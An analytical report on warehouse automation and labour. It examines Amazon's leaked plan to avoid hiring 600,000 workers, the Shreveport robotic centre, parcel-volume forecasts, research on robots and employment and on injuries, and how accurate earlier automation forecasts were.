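The robotics team's ultimate goal is to automate 75% of Amazon's operations, but it isn't clear what that is a percentage of. Amazon says that robots already assist with about 75% of its deliveries, which may mean only that a robot moved the shelf holding the item. If the goal means that machines handle 75% of items at every step, the labour saved depends on how much work people still do around them. For example, if the machines save 70% of the direct work on those items, and each hour saved adds 0.2 hours of support work, a building would need 42% less labour.

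### Half, or a third?

If 1.2 million people handle twice as many items, labour per item falls by half, or about 7.4% a year over the nine years from 2024 to 2033.

The avoided hires suggest that robots account for only part of the expected halving in labour per item. If every employee's work grew in proportion to sales, doubling sales without any improvement in productivity would take 2.4 million people. But Amazon's 1.2 million employees plus the 600,000 avoided hires make only 1.8 million. Amazon must therefore expect to need a quarter less labour per item by 2033 even without the new robots. The robots then remove a third of what is left, bringing the total cut to half.

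However, not all of the 1.2 million people work in warehouses. Doubling sales doesn't double the number of lawyers or software engineers, so part of the apparent improvement may come from staff whose numbers never depended on volume. The table shows how the credit changes with the number of employees whose work grows with sales, with the number of other employees held constant.

| US employees whose work grows with sales | Needed for doubled sales without the new robots | Fall in labour per item from other causes | Further fall from the robots | Total fall |
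|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million (everyone) | 1.8 million | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.9 million | 1.5 million | 17% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.6 million | 1.2 million | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The middle row is probably nearest the truth. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, which Del Rey puts at 4% of its corporate staff, so it had about 350,000 corporate staff worldwide. Not all of them are in the United States, but Amazon also has shop workers there. In the middle row the robots would save 40%, well above the 25% in the invented fulfilment centre with machines at every step.

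Cuts to office jobs could also help keep Amazon's total headcount flat. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the corporate workforce to shrink as the company uses more AI. If Amazon cut 50,000 office jobs and added 50,000 in operations, the headcount would stay at 1.2 million, but labour per item in the middle row would fall by 47% instead of 50%.

Sales growth matters even more. If sales grew by 50% instead of doubling, labour per item would fall by only a third with a flat workforce. The 1.2 million also excludes Amazon's drivers, and delivering twice as many parcels would presumably take many more of them.

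The plan would also require Amazon to avoid more hires per year after 2027, once it had converted the most suitable buildings. Avoiding 160,000 hires by the end of 2027 takes about 53,000 a year, while reaching 600,000 by 2033 takes about 73,000 a year after that.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon told the Times that the documents were incomplete and didn't represent its overall hiring strategy. Its spokeswoman, Kelly Nantel, said they reflected the view of one group. In an email to Gizmodo (*Leaked Amazon Plans Say Robots Will Help It Avoid Hiring 600,000 Workers*), she said that thousands of documents of varying accuracy circulate in the company. She also pointed to the 250,000 people Amazon was about to hire for the holidays.

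Karen Weise, who reported the story, said in a radio interview that some of the documents were presentations to the board, which had told the team to do more (Central Florida Public Media's *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs*). So the plan had support well above one engineering team. Amazon may still miss the target, and nobody outside the company can tell whether its finance department used these numbers.

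Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, went further than the official reply. When Del Rey asked whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees would have fewer once robots did more of the work, Brady said it would have 1,000 or more, because it would process more orders and need people to handle errors and maintain the machines. His answer is compatible with the leaked plan. A building that keeps 1,000 people and doubles its output halves its labour per item, and Amazon would count the people it didn't add as avoided hires.

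Udit Madan, who runs Amazon's worldwide operations, said the company has often used savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere, such as in new rural delivery depots. That may be true, but it concerns the total number of jobs and doesn't contradict the saving per item.

### Shreveport and its copies

The plan is modelled on a fulfilment centre in Shreveport, Louisiana, that opened in 2024 with about a thousand robots. The Times reported that Amazon employed a quarter fewer people there in 2024 than it would have without automation, and expected to employ about half as many in 2026, after adding more robots. Fortune had earlier reported an expected 25% cut in the "cost to serve" customers.

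"Without automation" probably means without the newest machines, as in one of Amazon's ordinary robotic centres. Shelf-carrying robots alone cut a manual warehouse's labour by about 30% in the earlier example, so a saving of 25% against a fully manual building would make Amazon's most advanced site worse than its old ones. Measured against a robotic centre, a saving of half by 2026 would be remarkable, and Amazon hasn't announced it.

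Shreveport also provides rare data on support work. It had about 2,000 employees when the Times reported, including more than 160 robotics technicians. If that was a quarter fewer than Amazon would otherwise have needed, the building avoided about 670 jobs out of 2,670. Since about 160 people look after the robots, the robots must then have taken over about 830 jobs' worth of direct work. That is 0.19 hours of support for each hour of direct work saved, close to the 0.2 assumed in the earlier examples. The ratio would be lower if an ordinary centre also needs some of the technicians, and higher if other staff spend time clearing jams.

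Technicians earn at least $24.45 an hour there, while most workers start at $19.50. At those rates, employing 25% fewer people cuts the wage bill by about 23.5%, so technicians' higher wages hardly reduce the saving. Technicians are also few, and at another heavily automated centre a manager told the Times that only about 100 of 2,500 jobs involved overseeing robots, according to Futurism.

Weise described large areas of the building with almost nobody in them, and others where many workers still did jobs that robots can't yet do efficiently or consistently. According to the Times, people hardly touch an item once it is in a package. To get from a quarter to a half, Amazon therefore has to automate work on loose items, especially picking, where robot arms have the most trouble.

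Amazon planned to use the Shreveport design in about 40 buildings by the end of 2027, beginning with one in Virginia Beach that opened in April 2025. That is about 15 a year, three times the pace of Walmart's rollout with Symbotic. Amazon designs its own equipment and doesn't have to wait for one supplier's backlog, but it would have to fit out a dozen or more large buildings and bring them up to full operation at once.

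Forty copies of Shreveport would not be enough to avoid 160,000 hires. Amazon expected Shreveport to employ 2,500 people once it was fully running. If each copy also employed 2,500 and automation had halved the staff it needed, the 40 copies would avoid 100,000 hires. If automation had cut the staff needed by only a quarter, they would avoid about 33,000. The copies may also be smaller, since the governor of Virginia promised only about 1,000 full-time jobs at Virginia Beach, including a delivery station. The remaining savings would have to come from older buildings.

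One of those, in Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, is five years old and has about 4,000 workers. Amazon projected that after a retrofit the building would process 10% more items with up to 1,200 fewer people. At the old rate, 10% more items would take 4,400 people, and the retrofitted building could have as few as 2,800, so labour per item would fall by up to 36%. Amazon said the final number could change and that some centres would have more employees after a retrofit.

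According to the documents, Stone Mountain would also depend more on temporary workers. If an agency employed them, Amazon's headcount would exclude them and the 36% would be too high. Amazon planned to let the workforce there shrink as people left, without layoffs.

### What happened in 2026

Amazon said in 2026 that it would more than double its number of robotic arms that year. The number of arms is more relevant to labour than the total number of robots, because arms do work that people do with their hands. But there may still be few arms after the increase, and Amazon didn't say how many hours of labour they would save.

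Amazon launched Blue Jay, its main new robotic system of autumn 2025, in October and had stopped using it by 25 February 2026. The system hung several robotic arms over one workspace and combined three robotic stations into one that could pick, stow and consolidate items. At the launch, Brady told employees that "These systems are not experiments", India Seatrade News reported. Blue Jay was then working at a site in South Carolina, where it could handle about 75% of the types of item Amazon stores, according to Greenawalt (2025), in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*.

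In its note on the change, Amazon gave no reason and said that other projects would use the technology. Engineers had taken Blue Jay from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three years or more for earlier arms such as Robin, by testing dozens of prototypes in simulation. Faster development makes it cheaper to try a machine and drop it, so dropping one isn't necessarily a setback. But because a new robot may be dropped, a forecaster shouldn't count it as soon as it is announced. Robin's record of handling billions of packages is much better evidence than an announcement.

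At the same time, Amazon announced Project Eluna, software to help managers decide where people should work. It uses past and live data from across the building to predict bottlenecks, and a manager can ask it where to move staff to avoid one. Amazon planned to try it first on sorting at a Tennessee centre during the 2025 holidays. Software like this could save labour without new robots. For example, if workers spend a tenth of their shifts waiting because packages arrive in waves, and better staffing halves the wait, the building needs about 5% less labour.

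Business Insider visited the Tracy site again in autumn 2026. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish account of the visit, describes hundreds of robots transporting goods and sorting packages, and staff who now do more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. It reports that the robots haven't made the staff redundant. Mohammed Khan, a senior manager there, said he couldn't predict whether robots would eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own (IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026)). Neither account gives the number of packages and hours before and after the robots were introduced, so the visit is better evidence of how the work changed than of how much labour the robots saved.

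Holiday hiring is the only data series that goes back far enough to compare with Amazon's use of robots. The table draws on Fortune (2015), Fortune (2023) and NTD's *Amazon Plans to Hire 250,000 Workers for Holiday Season* (2025). The latest row comes from Hale's *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers* (2026).

| Year | Holiday hiring Amazon announced |
|---|---|
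| 2014 | 80,000 |
| 2015 | 100,000 |
| 2019 | 200,000 |
| 2021 and 2022 | 150,000 a year |
| 2023 to 2025 | 250,000 a year |
| 2026 | The most ever |

Amazon announced 250,000 hires for each peak season from 2023 to 2025, which could suggest that labour per package fell. If volume grew by 8% a year, the rate that doubles it in nine years, the 2025 peak had 17% more packages than the 2023 peak for the same number of announced hires. The record number announced in 2026 breaks that pattern. But the announcements are a weak measure of labour per package, because they mix full-time, part-time and seasonal jobs, and some of the hires replace people who have left.

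Record hiring is compatible with the avoided hires, since Amazon might have needed even more people without robots. But it is evidence against the idea, mentioned by India Seatrade News, that automation would particularly reduce the need for temporary workers at the peak. The plan for Stone Mountain also pointed to a smaller permanent staff and more temporary workers, which fits the economics of buying machines for ordinary volume and hiring people for December.

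### Delivery stations

Amazon's delivery stations have so few machines that automating them could save a lot of labour. In August 2026 Business Insider reported on Project Tetromino, an internal concept for "fully automated" stations. GeekWire says the project could use equipment from Boxbot, a small California company whose conveyors and storage trays put packages in delivery order. Boxbot says its process is up to ten times faster than manual work.

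The planning document set out a pilot costing about $103 million in 2028, five more sites in 2029 at about $85 million each, and ten more in 2030, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)仓储自动化再提速! 豪掷5.3亿美元推出”四连方”项目，配送效率飙升2.5倍* (2026). Each site would process parcels about 2.5 times as fast as a current station. Amazon spokesman Brad Glasser told GeekWire that the details were inaccurate and didn't reflect current plans, and called the project one of many early-stage concepts.

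A throughput 2.5 times as high would cut labour per parcel by 60% if the station kept the same number of staff, but the published figures don't include staffing. To pay back its $85 million cost in three years, before upkeep, a station would have to save about $28 million a year, or the pay of roughly 490 full-time workers. If an ordinary station has 200 workers, handling 2.5 times its volume by hand would take 500, so the automated station would have to run with about ten. Otherwise, Amazon would have to accept a longer payback, or also save on rent and trucks by replacing several stations with one.

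The timetable also limits the effect on a ten-year forecast. If Amazon kept to the leaked schedule, it would have 16 automated stations by the end of 2030. The Journal's ratio of 670 employees per facility implies that Amazon has about 2,300 buildings worldwide. Many of them aren't delivery stations, but 16 would still be a small start. Walmart took four years to go from its first Symbotic contract to a wide rollout. If Amazon took as long after a 2028 pilot, its wide rollout would come in 2032, leaving about four years of the forecast for the savings to build up.

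## If each package needs less labour, do total hours and jobs fall?

Amazon's leaked plan would halve labour per item and still keep about 1.2 million people employed in the United States, because the company hoped to sell twice as much. The total depends on both numbers:

total hours = packages × labour hours per package

Suppose a building handles 10,000 packages a week at six minutes each, which takes 1,000 hours. New machines save a third of the labour, so each package takes four minutes and the week's work falls to 667 hours. If the building then handles 15,000 packages, it needs 1,000 hours again. In general, if machines save a fraction *s* of the labour per package, total hours stay the same when volume grows by *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). Volume must grow by 33% to cancel a 25% saving, and by 100% to cancel a 50% saving.

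An executive at the online retailer Boxed said that tripling the business at its automated warehouse would take only 33% more labour, according to Axios' *Automation is raising pay before it cuts jobs* (2017). Labour per unit of business would fall by 56%, but total hours would rise by a third.

Headcount can still move differently from hours, as it did at UPS, where many of the jobs cut were part-time.

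### How many parcels will there be?

Americans received 23.1 billion parcels in 2025, 3.3% more than the year before, according to Pitney Bowes' *Parcel Shipping Index* (2026). Volume grew by 13.5% a year from 2016 to 2021, but by only 1.6% a year from 2021 to 2025. Pitney Bowes, which sells shipping services and equipment, expects about 31 billion parcels in 2031, within a range of roughly 25 to 35 billion. The table extends the company's growth rates to ten years, beyond its own forecast.

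| Parcel growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Packages after ten years | Labour saving that leaves hours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Conservative forecast | +10% | 9% |
| 1.6% | Actual, 2021–2025 | +17% | 15% |
| 3.3% | Actual, 2025 | +38% | 28% |
| 5% | "Most likely" forecast | +63% | 39% |
| 8% | Optimistic forecast | +116% | 54% |

The 5% rate looks high. FreightWaves' *Study* reported an earlier Pitney Bowes forecast of 5% annual growth after 2022, leading to 28 billion parcels in 2028. Volume has grown by about 2.3% a year since 2022, and would now have to grow by 6.6% a year to reach that total. Postal Times' *US parcel market to grow 36% by 2030, Pitney Bowes says* reports that ShipMatrix, a parcel consulting firm, expects 4% a year over three years. A rate of 2–4% seems more sensible. Over ten years, a cut in labour per package of 18% at 2% growth, or 32% at 4% growth,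 would leave total hours unchanged.

Parcel volumes change far more at individual companies than across the market. In 2025 Amazon delivered 9% more parcels and FedEx 5% more, while UPS and the Postal Service each delivered about 9% fewer. If Amazon kept growing at that rate, it would have to cut labour per package by about 8% every year to keep its hours from rising. UPS's hours would fall by almost 9% even if its buildings became no more efficient. Some of that work has presumably moved to Amazon's own stations, along with the parcels UPS gave up for Amazon.

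These figures also say little about warehouses that supply shops, such as Walmart's regional centres. Their volume depends on what the shops sell.

### Would cheaper handling bring in more parcels?

If robots make delivery cheaper, people might order more, and handling the extra orders would use up some of the saved hours. The effect is probably small, because handling labour is a small part of what a shopper pays. Amazon planned to save about 30 cents an item, or 48 cents on an order of 1.6 items. Even if Amazon passed on all of that, the price of a $50 order would fall by only about 1%. If shoppers were so sensitive to price that a 1% cut brought in 5% more orders, a 33% saving in labour hours would shrink to 30%.

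Large enough price changes affect warehouse work. Bauer and Fernández Guerrico (2023), in *Effects of E-commerce on Local Labor Markets*, studied US states that began requiring out-of-state online retailers to collect sales tax, which removed part of those retailers' price advantage over shops. Employment and wages in transport and warehousing fell. But state sales taxes are mostly 4–7% of the price, several times the saving in the Amazon example.

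Carriers may also keep the saving as profit. In 2025 their average revenue per parcel rose by 2.9%, to $9.34. Faster delivery could attract customers without any price cut, though that effect is hard to measure. Still, most of the growth needed to offset the labour that robots save has to come from people moving their shopping online for other reasons, which would probably have happened without the robots.

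### What happened where firms bought robots

*Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) provides the closest comparison of similar warehouses with and without robots. It reports a survey of 1,506 hourly workers in 16 fulfilment centres belonging to one US online retailer. The company has about 25 centres, which sell the same goods and divide the work the same way. Roughly a third use robots to help pick orders, a third use conveyors and a third use carts that pickers pull by hand.

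Personnel records showed that the retailer didn't lay people off after robots arrived, and Kowalski found no statistically significant link between a building's technology and its headcount. This could mean that the robotic centres handle more orders with the same staff, but headcount alone can't confirm that. With so few buildings, each employing 50 to 400 people, Kowalski could also easily have missed a 10% or 20% difference in headcount.

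Other research looks at local jobs and wages after Amazon opens a building. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, found that warehouse employment in a US county was about 30% higher two years after a fulfilment centre opened, with no broad gain in the county's total employment. By contrast, the economist Evan Cunningham, as quoted by Human Progress, found that Amazon's arrival in a metropolitan area raised the employment rate by 1.0 percentage point and average wages by 0.7%, as jobs shifted from retail and wholesale towards warehousing and other services. The findings may differ partly because a metropolitan area includes more of the places workers commute from than a county does.

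*How Amazon Shapes Local Labour Markets* (Tramontano, Cirillo and Guarascio, 2025) found net losses in both jobs and pay per person in Italy, especially near delivery stations. *Creative Destruction?* (Chava, Oettl and colleagues, 2022) used payroll records for 2.6 million US retail workers and found that a large online retailer's new fulfilment centres cut retail workers' income in nearby counties by 2.4%, mainly through shorter hours.

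All four studies measure the effect of a new warehouse, whether or not it has robots. They're good evidence that online retail moves work from shops to warehouses, but they can't show what happens when an existing warehouse automates.

The best evidence on whether total hours fall comes from factories. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) followed about 47,000 Dutch industrial firms from 2009 to 2020, of which 218 imported robots. Compared with similar firms, the adopters' output rose by 14.9% and their hours by 4.3%. Labour per unit of output therefore fell by about 9%, but total hours rose because output grew by more than the 10% needed to offset that fall.

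When robot adopters' share of sales in an industry rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between firms), hours at competing firms fell by 6%. Adopters employed 6.8% of the workers in the sample, so a 0.3% fall in everyone else's hours would wipe out the adopters' gain. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites research that found the same pattern in France and Spain. A study of adopters alone will therefore make robots look better for employment than they are.

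Studies of whole regions avoid this problem. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) summarises the best-known one, in which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared US local labour markets. They found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If 60% of people work, that's about three jobs lost per robot. A similar study in Germany found no net local job loss, because new jobs in business services made up for the factory jobs lost.

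The American figure of three jobs lost per robot can't be applied to each warehouse robot. At that rate, Amazon's million robots would have eliminated 3 million jobs, about twice as many as the company has. Factory robots weld, paint and assemble, while most warehouse robots carry shelves. The Dutch study also provides little direct evidence about warehouses, since only 0.6% of the transport and logistics firms in it adopted robots.

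The finding about rivals probably also applies to warehouses and parcel sorting, and may be stronger there. A factory can take customers from competitors abroad, but a parcel delivered in Ohio usually comes from a warehouse and a carrier in the United States. When an automated network grows by taking parcels from a less automated one, the jobs it adds partly replace jobs at its competitor.

### Which jobs go and which ones come

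Robots add work for technicians, floor monitors and remote helpers. Amazon's Shreveport figures imply about 190 new support jobs for every 1,000 jobs' worth of direct work that machines take over. Remote helpers can work from another state or country, so a town can lose more jobs than the effective labour figures indicate.

Oxford Economics' *Checking the count* (2026) lists engineering and maintenance roles among the fastest-growing in US warehouses between 2014 and 2024, though they grew from a small base. Over the same period, total employment rose from 749,000 to 1.9 million, and the share of jobs that consist of moving goods rose from 66% to 73%. On those figures, people who move goods filled more than three-quarters of the new jobs.

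For the workers who remain, the job often gets simpler. An employee who wrote training materials for Kowalski's retailer said a picker could start working with robots after an hour's instruction, compared with several weeks for the older methods. MHL News' *Job Quality Will Shift for Warehouse Workers* argues that simpler picking also makes it easier to hire temporary workers instead of permanent ones, which would suit Amazon's plan for Stone Mountain.

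Pay follows the same division. After robots arrived at the Dutch firms, hourly wages fell by about 5% for manual workers doing routine tasks and rose by about 3% for everyone else. Much of this gap reflects who worked at those firms. When Acemoglu and colleagues followed the same people over time, the loss shrank to about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero, and the gain shrank to 1.5%.

### Is a faster hour the same amount of labour?

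An investigation by the news organisation Reveal, summarised in Carrier Management (2020), found that Amazon expected workers to pick about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. Based on the earlier breakdown of picking time, a picker's rate would rise from 100 items an hour to about 333 if robots eliminated all the travelling and searching. Any further increase has to come from less paperwork or from people working faster.

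Hours per package fall when machines take over work, but also when people work faster. If hours per package fall by a third but people work 20% faster, human effort per package falls by only 20%. The rest of the saving comes from the faster pace, and it's less secure. Employers can raise the pace only up to a point, and a union contract, a new law or a shortage of applicants could reverse the gain. A forecast should still count hours, since employers pay for hours, but it shouldn't assume that the pace will keep rising for ten years.

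Recorded pace isn't entirely reliable. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a two-year study of Amazon workers, found gaps between the labour the tracking system recorded and the work people did, as well as "tricks" workers used to cope with the system.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023), the best study of injuries, links robots to 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones, and attributes at least part of the increase to the faster pace. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) defines severe injuries as those that keep people off work, such as broken bones. Non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often put a worker on light duty instead.

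This distinction helps reconcile some figures that seem to contradict each other. OnLabor cites a union-backed analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, which counts light-duty cases as serious injuries. In that analysis, Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, 54% more than its other sites. If lost-time cases made up half of the injuries at non-robotic sites, a 40% fall in those cases and a 77% rise in the rest would increase the total by about 18%. If they made up a fifth, the increase would be 54%.

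By contrast, Amazon claims that its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries than its non-robotic ones in 2022, and 18% fewer injuries that led to time off (Retail Brew, 2023). Neither this comparison nor the 2019 one accounts for differences in the kind of goods or the size of the building, which is a good reason to give the academic study more weight.

*Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, reports that an internal Amazon study in 2021 estimated that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or 194 an hour, before the risk of lower-back injury increased. If each item takes one movement, someone picking 400 an hour would reach that limit in under five hours. Slowing to 194 an hour for the whole shift would roughly double the labour per item at that station.

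Amazon didn't impose the limit, and it also rejected a proposal from another internal study to slow the work. A spokeswoman told ABC News (*Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*) that a second team had reviewed that study and found it invalid. Amazon also says a judge in Washington state ruled that the evidence didn't support claims that its pace is hazardous.

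Injuries reduce total hours only slightly. Even if each of those 7.9 injuries led to a month off work, the loss would be about 0.7% of working time. Some time off is also unpaid. *Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years* (Day, 2023) describes a survey in which more than two-thirds of Amazon's US warehouse workers had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion.

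Some robotic warehouses don't speed people up. At Kowalski's retailer, workers in robotic buildings reported similar physical and mental demands to workers pulling carts, but less control over their work, less job security and lower satisfaction. Workers who stood at a station while robots brought them shelves had a harder time than those who walked alongside a robot.

### Do robots create warehouse jobs?

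Companies that sell or use the machines often say that automation adds jobs, or at least, like Amazon, deny that a warehouse will need fewer people. The survey by MIT and Mecalux reported that automation expands the workforce. Boxed pointed out that it had automated without laying anyone off.

Economists are mostly more pessimistic about the industries that automate. A study by David Autor of MIT, covering 19 countries over 35 years, found that automation reduced employment in the sectors that automated but not overall, according to Axios. Oxford Economics estimates that about 60% of transport and logistics jobs could be automated over the next 20 years, according to eWeek's *Economists Warn*, though that figure includes drivers.

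Estimates of what could be automated make poor forecasts. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) used a language model to score how closely 16 robot capabilities match the abilities each job requires. Warehousing was among the most exposed industries. Forklift drivers ranked sixth of 774 occupations, and airline pilots were also in the top twenty. Sartor and colleagues describe their scores as an upper bound that leaves out cost, readiness and adoption.

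Much of the disagreement is about what to compare. Companies compare their payroll with last year's, but the comparison that matters to workers is with the number of jobs there would have been without the robots. On that comparison, the economists have the better case. Cheaper handling seems to bring in few extra parcels, so nearly all of the labour saved reduces the total hours that warehouses would otherwise have needed.

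A fall in total hours and jobs is much less certain than a fall in labour per package. Oman Observer's *Task ain't easy* puts US warehouse employment at nearly 1.8 million, 9% below its 2022 peak, while parcel volume rose by 7% between 2022 and 2025. Robots may have contributed to the job losses, but warehouses had also hired too many people during the pandemic. With parcel volume growing at 3.3% a year, total hours would fall only if labour per package fell by more than 28% over ten years. At a carrier that is losing parcels, total hours would fall even if labour per package stayed the same.

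If total hours shrink, they will probably shrink slowly enough for employers to manage the decline by replacing fewer of the people who leave. There would then be few layoffs, and most of the loss would fall on people who would otherwise have been hired.

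## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Many forecasts of warehouse automation cannot be checked because the forecasters gave no date or never defined what they were counting. Those with a number and a deadline mostly overestimated how quickly companies would install machines. Official projections also underestimated how many people would move goods by hand, though probably for a different reason.

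### Fifty thousand robotic warehouses

The market research firm ABI Research forecast in *50,000 Warehouses to Use Robots by 2025 as Barriers to Entry Fall* (2019) that more than 50,000 warehouses worldwide would use robots by 2025, up from just under 4,000 in 2018, and that over 4 million robots would be working in them. In FreightWaves' *Warehousing employment stalled in 2019. Why?* (2019), John Paul Hampstead quoted ABI's US figures of 2,500 robotic warehouses at the end of 2018 and a forecast 23,000 by 2025.

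ABI Research's earlier forecast of the world total looks about right. Its *Number of Warehouses Using Robotics* (2025) forecasts 128,893 robotic warehouses in 2032, after growth of 13.8% a year from 2024, which implies about 46,000 in 2024 and 52,000 in 2025. But this checks ABI's forecast against ABI's own figures, and the 2025 figure was itself a projection. If ABI now counts more kinds of robot than it did in 2018, part of the growth comes from the wider definition.

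The forecast of 23,000 robotic warehouses in the United States in 2025 was probably too high. ABI says Asia-Pacific will have about half of all deployments, which would leave about 26,000 for the rest of the world. The American forecast would leave only 3,000 of those for Europe, Canada, Latin America and everywhere else. If the United States had half of the 26,000, its total would be about 13,000, which is 57% of the forecast but still five times as many as in 2018.

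The forecast of 4 million robots was almost certainly too high. In *Over Half Million Mobile Robots to be Shipped to Warehouses Globally*, ABI Research later forecast that shipments of mobile robots to warehouses would grow by almost 40% a year from 2021 and exceed 500,000 in 2030. At that rate, manufacturers would have shipped about 24,000 in 2021 and 265,000 in total from 2021 to 2025. Adding Amazon's million gives fewer than 1.3 million. Robot arms and older machines would raise the total but are unlikely to triple it.

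The number of robots per warehouse matters more for labour than the number of warehouses that use them. Spreading 265,000 robots over 52,000 warehouses would give each about five, and five mobile robots don't save many hours in a large building. ABI could therefore be right about how many warehouses use robots even if the effect on labour per package stayed small.

### Ten years from a fully automated order

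On 30 April 2019 Scott Anderson, director of Amazon Robotics Fulfillment, dismissed the idea that Amazon would soon run fully automated warehouses. He told reporters visiting a Baltimore warehouse that the technology was at least ten years away from fully automating the processing of a single order (Reuters, *Amazon dismisses idea automation will eliminate all its warehouse jobs soon*). His forecast could be proved wrong before 30 April 2029 but can't be confirmed until then.

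The forecast still looks sound after seven and a half years. Amazon relies on people to pick loose items, and it dropped its Blue Jay picking robot within months of launching it. Taken literally, though, the forecast would be wrong if Amazon processed a single order without anyone touching it. Amazon could probably do that in a demonstration today, since it has machines that can pick some items, wrap them and sort the parcels. A fairer test is whether it routinely processes orders that way, because Anderson was talking about robots that would benefit the business.

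Anderson had a reason to play down automation, since critics were attacking Amazon for automating jobs. His forecast is also hard to check because people can disagree about what "fully" means. Hampstead wrote in the same year that the world's first completely robotic warehouse had opened in 2018. Both men can be right if that building handled a narrow range of goods.

### What companies expected of themselves

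The trade association MHI and the consultancy Deloitte survey supply chain executives every year. MHI's members include makers of warehouse equipment. The survey covers which technologies the executives' companies use and which they expect to use within five years, so readers can check earlier expectations against later surveys.

| Survey | Technology | In use | Expected within five years | Later result |
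|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI | 13% | 62% | 27% in 2024 |
| 2021 | Robotics | 38% | 90% | 52% in 2026, from another survey |
| 2022 | AI | 15% | 73% | 28% in the 2025 survey; due 2027 |
| 2022 | Robotics | 28% | 79% | Due 2027 |
| 2025 | Robotics | – | 83% | Due 2030 |
| 2026 | Robotics | – | 73% | Due 2031 |

Artificial intelligence gives the clearest test. Robotics 24/7's *MHI's annual report sees inflection point, investment spike, for digital technologies* (2019) reported that executives expected adoption to reach 62% in five years, and MHI's *The Collaborative Supply Chain* (2024) put it at 27%. Adoption rose 14 percentage points from 13%, which is 29% of the 49-point gain executives expected. In 2019, 79% also thought AI would be a core competency within three years, a stronger claim than expecting to use it.

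Trebilcock (2021) reported in *2021 MHI Annual Industry Report Looks at Innovation in Materials Handling* that 38% of companies used robotics and another 23% planned to within two years, which would have brought the total to 61% by 2023. He also reported that 90% expected to be using all 11 technologies in the survey, including robotics, AI and blockchain, "to some degree" by 2026. That forecast failed, since only 28% were using AI at the end of 2024 and the rest could hardly have caught up in a little over a year.

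The 52% comes from Supply Chain Management Review's robotics study, whose respondents were probably keener on robots than average. If the two surveys are comparable, robotics use rose 14 points, 27% of the 52-point rise companies expected. But the 38% starting point may be too high. In MHI's *Evolution to Revolution* (2022), 28% of companies used robotics, and use of cloud computing had dropped from 57% to 40% in one year. Companies don't abandon technology that fast, so most of the drop must come from different people answering the survey. An error of about ten points therefore means little in these surveys, but the 35-point miss on AI is too large for a change in respondents to explain.

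In 2022, MHI wrote that adoption had generally been slower than expected in every year of its surveys. This admission is more credible because MHI promotes automation on its members' behalf and had little reason to exaggerate its earlier misses. It then added "Until now" and went on to forecast that AI use would reach 73% by 2027. By the end of 2024, AI use had reached 28%, according to *Digital Investments Cover End‑to‑End Supply Chains* (Miller, 2025).

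The figure respondents expected for robots in five years' time barely changed, from 79% in 2022 to 83% in both 2024 and 2025. Respondents seem to be describing what they think will happen rather than projects they have budgeted for. Average supply chain spending fell from $26 million in 2023 to $13 million in 2024, below the $14 million of 2019.

Forecasts from another of MHI's questions cannot be scored, because the surveys set no threshold for when digital supply chains would count as the "predominant model". In Forkliftaction's *Talent remains a challenge* (2020), eight in ten respondents expected this within five years. A year later 83% expected the same, according to ANSI (2021), the American standards institute, and in 2022 more than 75% expected it by 2027. However, 20% of the 2020 respondents thought it had already happened.

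### Counting the jobs

Official job projections are easier to check. Every two years in the 2010s, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected US employment in each occupation ten years ahead, and it later counted the actual jobs. For 2012 to 2022 it projected growth of 11% among labourers who move freight, stock and other materials by hand, from about 2.2 million to 2.4 million. The number had already reached 2.4 million in 2014, and by 2022 it was about 2.9 million, roughly a third more than in 2012. For 2014 to 2024 the Bureau projected growth of 5%, but the actual rise was about 20%.

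The Bureau also overestimated job losses among postal workers. It expected the number of Postal Service mail sorters and sorting-machine operators to fall by nearly half between 2010 and 2020, from 142,000 to 73,000, but nearly 100,000 remained in 2020, a fall of about 30%. The number of hand packers fell from just under 700,000 in the early 2010s to around 600,000 a decade later while the number of movers grew rapidly, so a forecast that assumed packers would follow movers would have been wrong.

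These errors are weak evidence of how well the forecasts predicted automation. A job projection combines a guess about volume with a guess about labour per unit, and the rapid growth of online shopping, followed by the pandemic, would have made the volume guess wrong even if the labour guess had been perfect. Hampstead proposed a better test in 2019. He noted that growth in warehouse jobs had slowed from 8% a year to 2.7%, and said that if online sales continued to outpace warehouse employment, this would show the effect of automation.

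The split didn't continue, because warehousing hours rose sharply along with parcels during the pandemic. Since 2022 parcels have grown while warehouse jobs have fallen, so Hampstead's test now gives the result he expected. But some of that fall came from the end of the pandemic hiring rush, so his forecast was at best three years early.

The most famous estimate of the period, *The Future of Employment* (2013) by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, rated how likely occupations were to be automatable rather than forecasting job numbers. Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning experts to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on those labels, using features such as how much dexterity or persuasion a job needs. They applied the model to 702 occupations and found 47% of US employment at high risk, meaning a probability above 70%.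 Hand movers scored 85%, forklift drivers 93% and postal mail sorters 79%.

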